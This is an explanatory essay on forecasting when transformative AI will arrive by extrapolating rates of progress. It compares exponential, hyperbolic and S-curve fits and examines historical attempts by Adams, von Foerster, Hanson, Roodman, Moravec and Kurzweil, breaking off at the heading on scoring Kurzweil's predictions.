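# The speed of technological progress as evidence that transformative AI is near

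## How an argument from speed to a date works

Many forecasters who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world soon argue that AI systems, or the computers they run on, are improving so fast that a transformation must be close. Versions of this argument are more than a century old, and the earliest were about technology in general. The versions measure different things and reach different dates, but they follow much the same steps. The forecaster picks a quantity that is growing, works out how fast it grows, decides how large it has to become, and calculates when it will get there.

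Speed alone is not enough to predict a date. Estimating when a car will arrive requires knowing the remaining distance as well as the speed, and assuming that the car is on the right road and that nothing will block it. AI forecasts require the same kinds of information and assumptions, and most disagreement about the forecasts is about these rather than the speed.

### What counts as transformative AI

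Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
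- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.

Transformative AI is a looser target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can, or superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any person's in nearly every field. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many other human abilities.

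Open Philanthropy found that most people took "transformative AI" to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution", a much smaller change than it intended. To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change that followed any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

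According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total-factor productivity (the part of economic growth not explained by extra workers and capital) by at least three to five times the historical average. Another common definition is a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that without such a figure, it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean.

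Forecasters who agree about the technology can still give dates years apart if they define transformative AI differently. The first two items on Karnofsky's list concern what AI systems can do, while the economists' definition requires the effects to have reached the economy.

### Five premises

The yardstick is the quantity whose change a forecaster treats as the speed of progress. It might be computing power per dollar, or the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The rate of progress is how much the yardstick changes per unit of time, and the threshold is the value at which the forecaster expects the transformation to arrive.

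Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, and whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. If a measure goes from 100 to 200 to 400 in successive years, its yearly gain rises from 100 units to 200, but it still doubles once a year. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

To get from a rate to a date, the forecaster needs five premises:

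1. The yardstick measures the right thing.
2. Its curve will continue.
3. The forecaster knows the threshold.
4. Progress points toward the threshold.
5. Nothing else holds the outcome back.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The yardstick may not measure the right thing. Sarma and colleagues warn that the relationship between general intelligence and what researchers can measure, such as scores on standard tests, is unclear. Scores also become less informative once developers work to raise them or the test questions leak into the training data. Extrapolating the curve assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

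The threshold is hard to set because no definition of transformative AI states how much computing power, or what length of task, corresponds to an industrial revolution. The forecaster has to argue for that conversion separately, and any error in it carries over to the date.

The premise about where progress points is separate from the premise about the yardstick. The first concerns which abilities are improving and whether they lead to the outcome in the forecast. Examination scores might measure a real ability and keep rising on trend without AI systems getting any closer to running a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate the question of whether the current trajectory continues from the question of whether it leads to the right destination.

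The last premise covers the steps between building a capable machine and that machine changing the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then businesses and consumers use it widely, and then it begins to affect productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. The gaps can be long. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so this example shows that a gap can exist but is a poor guide to how long it will be for AI.

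Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. It also reports Diane Coyle and John Poquiz's finding that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. If that is right, a forecaster who defines the transformation by growth statistics could record it late or miss part of it.

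### Four curves through the same readings

The premise that the curve will continue doesn't specify which curve, and the forecast date depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a measure of progress stood at 50 a year ago and stands at 100 today, and the forecaster puts the threshold at 6,400.

If progress has a constant speed, the time left is T = D/v, where D is the distance left to the threshold and v is the gain per year. With a distance of 6,300 and a gain of 50 last year, the threshold is 126 years away.

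If growth is exponential, the yardstick multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and the time left until it reaches the threshold is T = d × log2(threshold / present value). Here d is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. For example, if the threshold is 64 times the present value, six doublings remain. At one doubling a year, the transformation would arrive in six years.

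Hyperbolic growth is faster still. Its formula is x = c/(t∗ − t), where x is the yardstick, t is the time, c is a constant and t∗ is a fixed date in the future. As t approaches t∗, the denominator shrinks to zero and x goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. The readings of 50 and 100 put t∗ exactly one year from today, and the yardstick passes 6,400 about six days before that. No real quantity becomes infinite, so t∗ is best understood as a date by which growth must have stopped following the formula, which doesn't describe what happens instead.

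An S-curve starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The most common form is the logistic curve, y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the yardstick, y′ its rate of change, k the early growth rate and L the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the curve's shape using the term in brackets. While y is small compared with L, this term is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. As y approaches L, the term shrinks toward zero and growth stops. The yardstick gains most per year when it is halfway to the ceiling, and it can reach the threshold only if the ceiling is higher than the threshold.

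The table compares the curves. Both S-curves pass through 100 today, with an early doubling time of one year.

| Curve | Reading two years ago | Time to a threshold of 6,400 | Time to a threshold of 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant speed | 0 | 126 years | 1,278 years |
| Exponential | 25 | 6 years | 9.3 years |
| Hyperbolic | 33 | just under 1 year | just under 1 year |
| S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | 25 | 7.5 years | never |
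| S-curve, ceiling 5,000 | 25 | never | never |

The right-hand column shows the effect of getting the threshold wrong by a factor of ten. On the exponential, this moves the date by about 3.3 doubling times, because log2(10) is about 3.3, however far off the threshold is. That tolerance is probably much of the appeal of exponential arguments, because a forecaster can be very vague about the threshold and still name a decade. A yardstick that reads ten times too high does the same limited damage, since it shifts the whole curve in time. But at constant speed, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by more than a thousand years, and under an S-curve it can mean that the threshold is never reached.

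An error in the doubling time changes the whole estimate in proportion. If the true doubling time is eighteen months rather than twelve, the six years become nine, and a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by five years instead of 3.3. The error in years grows with the distance to the threshold. Once the threshold is more than a hundred times the present value, overestimating the doubling time by 50% shifts the date more than overestimating the threshold tenfold.

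### Why early data cannot settle the curve

In this example, one more reasonably accurate past reading would distinguish constant speed, exponential growth and hyperbolic growth from one another, but not the exponential from the S-curves. The S-curve with a ceiling of 5,000 stays within about 2 per cent of the exponential throughout the past, a difference too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. Two years from now, the exponential is at 400 and the S-curve is at 377. In the sixth year, the exponential reaches 6,400, while the S-curve is at about 2,830 and will never reach the threshold because its ceiling is too low.

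Sandberg and colleagues show that the problem is general. Early data tell us a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point, and the reverse is true after the turning point. They also construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect early measurements would leave the ceiling unknown. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds the same difficulty in AI data. It reanalyses METR's task results by fitting four shapes of curve, one of them with a ceiling. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

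People who fit S-curves anyway tend to predict that growth will level off too early and too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the fits usually place the turning point close to the present, and early estimates of the ceiling drift toward twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that, whatever the software, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling.

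Knowing what drives growth helps a forecast more than fitting the curve more closely. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the turning point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 runs, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they supplied it, though any single run was much less certain. For an AI forecaster, the equivalent would be some understanding of what drives the chosen measure up and what might run out. Failing to locate a ceiling from early data is no reason to assume exponential growth, since there may still be one.

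### From slow progress to a distant date

Sceptics can also argue that because progress is slow, the transformation must be far off. This argument uses the same formulas, with a small v or a long d, and has most of the same weak points.

One mistake is to measure progress along an exponential in absolute units. In the example, the yardstick takes six years to reach 6,400. After three years it is at 800, which is 11 per cent of the way. A sceptic who divided the remaining distance by the average yearly gain so far would predict another 24 years, but the curve takes three more. Another mistake is to fit an S-curve too early. Such fits bend too soon and too low, so they can show a ceiling below the threshold when the data don't justify any ceiling.

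Reversing the argument also changes the premise that nothing else holds the outcome back. An optimist needs reaching the threshold to be sufficient for the transformation, whereas a sceptic needs it to be necessary, so that no other route leads there sooner. The sceptic's requirement is demanding under Karnofsky's detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy. Evidence that AI is slow to take over ordinary jobs would bear on one of these developments, but would not show how soon AI systems could do the work of scientists.

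## Forecasts from the long-run acceleration of history

Some forecasters apply the argument to all of human history, which they can do without knowing how AI works. People lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years, then mostly by farming for about ten thousand, and industrial economies are only about 250 years old. If each age is much shorter than the one before, the next great change should come soon.

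### Henry Adams's two calculations

The American historian Henry Adams tried twice to quantify the pattern. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) used coal as his measure. He wrote that the useful power the world got from coal roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that power every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

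A steady ten-year doubling is only exponential growth. To show that the doubling time was shrinking, Adams needed slower doublings in earlier centuries, but he had no data for them. He proposed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century and assumed the same rate back to 1400 to save trouble. He wrote that the exact period mattered little until people admitted that progress was accelerating. He concluded from the rate of progress since 1800 that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

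Coal use did not keep doubling every ten years. That rate would produce a thousandfold increase in a century, but world energy use rose about tenfold in the twentieth century. At that rate, a liner would have had about 31 million horsepower by 2005. The *Queen Mary 2*, which entered service in 2004, has about 157,000. Adams had allowed for something like this, writing that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

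Five years later, Adams (1909) tried a different method in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dividing history into phases of thought by analogy with ice, water and steam. A religious phase had ended around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and a mechanical phase had followed. He assumed that the speed of thought in each phase was the square of the speed in the previous phase, and that each phase lasted the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the religious phase had lasted 90,000. The electric phase would last √300, or about seventeen, years and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

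Adams also considered a mechanical phase lasting a hundred years longer. The electric phase would then last √400 = 20 years and the final phase about four and a half, ending around 2025. He called the difference negligible. The lengths of the final phases do change little, but the end date moves by more than a century, so the forecast depends almost entirely on when he chose to end the mechanical phase.

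A worse defect is that the rule's answer depends on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months and end in 1905. Measured in centuries, the mechanical phase lasted 3, whose square root is 1.73, so the electric phase would end in 2073. Nothing in the rule makes the fourth phase the last, either. If phases are measured in years, repeated square roots approach one year but never fall below it, so the phases could go on forever. Adams offered the scheme as an experiment and invited physicists to try other values. He was also unsure what would happen at the limit, and thought it might be a long stationary period or a change as surprising as water turning to vapour.

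The word "singularity" came into the argument later. In mathematics it means a point where a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had said that the ever-accelerating progress of technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Fisher and Severini (2025) quote the remark in *Making AI Inevitable*, their study of the dispute over whether AI will transform society. The remark survives only in Ulam's recollection, and it includes no measure of progress or predicted date.

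### A population formula that reaches infinity

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It used the number of people on Earth to measure the acceleration of history.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate. More people could form larger coalitions against nature, develop better technology and raise the growth rate further. In the simplest version, the growth rate per person is proportional to the population N:

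dN/dt = a₀N²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by a constant a₀ every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, and N follows the hyperbola from the previous section.

The three fitted a slightly more general formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and the exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically the same as with an exponent of exactly 1. The formula missed the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so nobody could have meant the day seriously.

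It is less clear how seriously they meant the rest. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says it was a tongue-in-cheek way of showing that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper does call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the three defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

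The table sets the formula beside United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth under the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

The formula gives a population of about 2 trillion a month before doomsday. The actual population in October 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

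For more than thirty years, though, the formula did well. According to Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found in an essay in *Science* that it consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. A 1987 follow-up, listed by Umpleby, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday, while SciTechDaily says it fell behind around 1993. The exact year depends on the population estimates used.

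The growth rate had fallen below what the formula requires about two decades earlier, in the mid-1970s. The formula requires a growth rate that keeps rising, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). By 2020 it was below 1 per cent. Population stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because it had built up a lead, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula sound for twenty years after it had stopped describing actual growth.

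The underlying cause was a falling birth rate. The formula assumes that better technology keeps increasing the population. That was roughly right for most of history, because extra food mostly fed extra children. As countries grew richer in the twentieth century, people had smaller families, so technology could improve without population growing any faster. SciTechDaily reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut von Foerster had called for.

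Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that Birchenall considers the mathematics valid but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Of the five premises, the premise that the curve would continue failed because the process driving the growth changed.

### From more people to more ideas

Economists later put the same feedback into models of technology and output. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves its technology faster, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention without using it up. The second is that before the industrial age, better technology mostly supported more people at much the same low income. Together, these assumptions make the growth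 rate of population proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found roughly half a percentage point of extra yearly growth for each additional billion people. Von Foerster's constants imply about the same. Kremer's second test compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have developed faster, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. There are only a few cases, and the places differed in more than size, but they provide evidence about the mechanism that fitting a curve through time could not. Kremer didn't forecast a singularity, because his model also let population growth fall once incomes were high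 enough.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson modeled total world output over about two million years as a series of jumps between steady growth rates. In one of his fits, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

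Hanson estimated when the next jump would come by noting that each earlier growth mode had increased output by a factor of a few hundred before the next took over. On that basis a new mode might appear within the next century, though he called the suggestion weak, and it rests on two transitions. But his model is harder to refute than a hyperbolic one, because growth within a mode is steady, so a few decades without acceleration are only weak evidence against it.

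David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model. In his version, output grows faster as the economy gets larger, but random shocks with lasting effects push growth up or down, so the model produces a range of dates for infinite output instead of one. When Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median date was 2047. He didn't think output would become infinite. He concluded that the model is missing something, probably natural resources, and that steady growth shouldn't be taken for granted, since the same feedback could lead to an explosion or a collapse.

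A year later Tom Davidson published *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also for Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 10 per cent. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30 per cent a year, which would double it in under three years. At the current rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes more than two decades.

His main reason came from growth theory. In the old feedback loop, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. When birth rates fell, more output no longer led to more people. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, extra output could buy more AI systems and restore the loop. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, had made a similar argument for general readers. He wrote that slower population growth had cancelled von Foerster's singularity, and that AI might revive it by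 turning money into researchers.

### How much the ancient figures can support

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) objects that the data behind these curves are too poor to support them. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, or its output at any time before the modern era, and many of the figures are little better than guesses. Garfinkel thinks the record is about as consistent with another explanation, in which growth was slow for thousands of years and the industrial revolution then raised it once, for reasons specific to that event. If so, there is no general law that growth speeds up as the world gets larger, and past growth can't be used to predict when the next jump will come.

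Von Foerster's formula illustrates the problem. It gives a population of about 95 million for the year 1, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. It also puts the first human, a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. Von Foerster and his two colleagues noted this themselves, with some amusement.

One answer is that the acceleration is just as visible where the records are better. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev describes the formula's fit to the data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century as extraordinary. This evidence doesn't depend on guesses about antiquity, but it covers only one great change, which Garfinkel's alternative explains equally well. To show that acceleration is a general feature of history, a forecaster has to rely on the earlier periods, where the data are worst.

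The limited evidence from antiquity also suggests that growth didn't accelerate smoothly. Nautilus reports Birchenall's example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extrapolating the population trend since the start of farming, would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. Population growth had been speeding up, but it then fell short of that trend for over a millennium. Even poor data clearly show that growth is far faster today than in the ancient world, but they can't establish the shape of the curve in between, which is needed to date a transformation to within a few decades.

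### Looking for signs of acceleration in economic data

William Nordhaus used modern economic statistics instead of the ancient data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal article 2021), he asked what those statistics should look like if computing were about to set off runaway growth. In his model, that growth depends on how easily information technology can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily and keeps getting cheaper, productivity growth should speed up, and capital (machines, software and buildings) should earn a rising share of national income.

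Nordhaus looked for these and several related signs, mostly in American data, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the signs were missing, and productivity growth in particular was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had been rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be roughly a century away.

Supporters of the explosive-growth view can answer that the tests would detect an acceleration only after it had begun to affect the whole economy. If AI systems could do half the tasks in research, the half that people must still do would limit the pace, and output statistics might show little. Growth could then rise sharply when the last important tasks were automated, with few signs beforehand. Nordhaus's data also stop before the current generation of AI systems. Both points are fair, but the economic data still contained no positive evidence of an approaching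 singularity when he looked, so the case for one had to come from theory or from AI itself.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The strongest evidence against any smooth hyperbola is the recent, well-recorded slowdown in growth. The population growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. World output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by about 3 per cent a year since. Hyperbolic growth would have required both rates to rise.

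Fisher and Severini add evidence from economics that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over several decades. One explanation is that slow innovation in some sectors holds back others that depend on them. They also cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimates that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. That figure measures progress per researcher, so total progress can continue if the number of researchers grows fast enough.

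Roodman's model can account for part of the slowdown, because it allows for random slow stretches. But a model that allows for long slow stretches also gives less precise dates, and the slowdown has lasted half a century, which is a large share of the period for which good data exist.

Davidson and Alexander have the better reply, because they can explain what changed. People stopped turning extra output into extra people, and AI could take the place of those extra people. But this changes the argument. Von Foerster and Roodman get a date from the historical trend alone, without assuming anything about AI. In Davidson's version, growth accelerates only after AI capable of doing research arrives. History can support the claim that such AI would have very large effects, because more minds have tended to produce faster progress. But forecasters can't also use history to predict when that AI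 will arrive, because the trend that gave the dates has already broken, and the AI that could restore it is what they are trying to date.

This objection does not apply to Hanson's version, which does not depend on growth having risen after 1960. But it is based on two past transitions, and the data do not show what would cause a third.

### Which stretch of history to extrapolate

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like these are mostly about how to read history and much less about AI technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect continued AI development to have a profound effect on society, and sceptics. They say that taking a position requires answering three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, what time span is suitable for a prediction, and whether innovation will bring exponential growth, steady growth or stagnation.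 They hold that none of the answers can be scientifically proved.

The forecast depends mostly on how far back one looks. Economic growth looks steady or slowing over the past sixty years, but accelerating over the past four hundred. Over the past hundred thousand, it can look like either a smooth curve or two jumps. Fisher and Severini note that Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. At the other extreme, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang.

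The answer to Fisher and Severini's third question depends on whether new innovations come faster than new bottlenecks. If they do, each innovation makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating; otherwise, each advance requires more resources than the one before. Fisher and Severini think transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that the historical process has stayed much the same over very long periods and that technology will keep growing exponentially.

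Sceptics who fit curves to history have the same difficulty. The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that everything subject to competition follows an S-curve, and in 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet that levelled off at about 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at around 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his figure notional, but it was too low, as Sandberg and colleagues found early S-curve fits typically are. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, accepts the acceleration but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the growth spiral since about 1700 marks a terminal phase of human existence.

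Curve fitting can't settle which stretch of history to use, as Fisher and Severini argue, but evidence can help more than they suggest. Von Foerster's forecast depended on the claim that a larger population grows faster, and by the mid-1970s annual population figures showed that this was no longer true. When a forecaster names the process behind an acceleration, others can check it long before the forecast date. Adams named no process that anyone could measure for the years before 1840, so his readers could only wait for 1921.

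## Forecasts from growing computing power

Since the 1970s, many forecasters have measured progress toward AI by the price of computation. This measure has a unit and a long record, unlike Adams's speed of thought. Forecasters estimate how many calculations per second a human brain performs, then extend the trend in computing prices to find the year when a fixed sum of money will buy that many.

Forecasters care about computation per dollar, which was rising before chips existed and can keep rising by other means when components stop shrinking. People often call this trend Moore's law, but Gordon Moore's claim was narrower. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

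### Moravec's calculation

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this method for three decades. The best-known version, in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do much the same job:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
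3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that efficient programs can imitate what groups of neurons do without simulating each one. He conceded that his figure was probably too low for a full simulation.

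Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much Kasparov could apply, so the agreement is weak evidence.

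Moravec thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to reach the threshold. He priced 1 MIPS at $1,000 in 1990. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, it reaches 256 MIPS by 1998, which leaves 18.6 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. The arrival date then depends on which of his doubling times one uses.

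| Doubling time after 1998 | Period in which Moravec observed it | $1,000 buys a brain's worth in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2016 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 2026 |
| 24 months | Decades after the Second World War | 2035 |

Moravec predicted that computer hardware would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. That date fits a doubling of computing power every 18 months, though he believed the doubling time had already fallen to 12 months and might fall further.

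His earlier forecasts were much bolder. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new chips, but nobody funded one. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still said that a millionfold gap could close within a decade.

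In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain to 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and he cut the computer's price to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, or 6.6 more doublings. The forecast date barely moved, because newer data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

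AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2010 as Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec's book gave that year for a ten-million-dollar supercomputer. His date moved by a decade or two depending on who had to be able to afford the machine.

### The hardware arrived roughly on time

In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card with a list price of $999 that does about 56 trillion calculations a second. That is within a factor of two of Moravec's target and implies an average doubling time of about 18 months since 1998. The comparison favors Moravec because the price excludes the rest of the computer and the card reaches full speed only on work that splits into many parallel pieces, although neural networks do split this way.

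Moravec was right to distrust predictions that the trend was about to end. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chip features could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, and similar warnings in 1996 put the limit at 0.1 micrometres, but the industry got past both. Moravec's extrapolation of the price of computation worked better than his prediction of the technology behind it. He expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over within about a decade, but manufacturers stayed with silicon transistors.

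The pace has slowed since the 1990s. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), AI hardware now becomes 35 to 60 per cent more cost-effective each year, doubling about every 18 to 28 months. Limits on power, money and chip manufacturing will affect how long even this rate lasts.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on the same hardware trend in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people generally, but his range runs to 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared the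 brain with hardware in the same way and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), Ray Kurzweil extended the trend to technology in general. He argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress is exponential and the rate of exponential growth itself rises. In his data, computation per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by its end. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the overall curve keeps steepening.

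In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He used a separate calculation to date the singularity to 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, about the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, those built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

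Kurzweil's threshold of a billion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. By his figures, a year's output of machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he didn't think that was a profound enough change to count. His forecast depends even more on the growth rate. On his curve, computation per dollar doubles about every nine months between 2020 and 2045. At the current growth rate of 35 to 60 per cent a year, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second sometime between the 2080s and the 2110s.

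Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 was too optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000, or about $6,000 in 2019 money, would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the brain. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared this with a high-end Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion. That comparison left out graphics chips, but six of the best gaming cards, at about $1,000 each, would still have been about 250 times too slow. Closing that gap takes eight doublings, or 12 to 18 years at the current pace.

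Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the same trend in computing power to similar prices and dates. Moravec's forecast was nearly right because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

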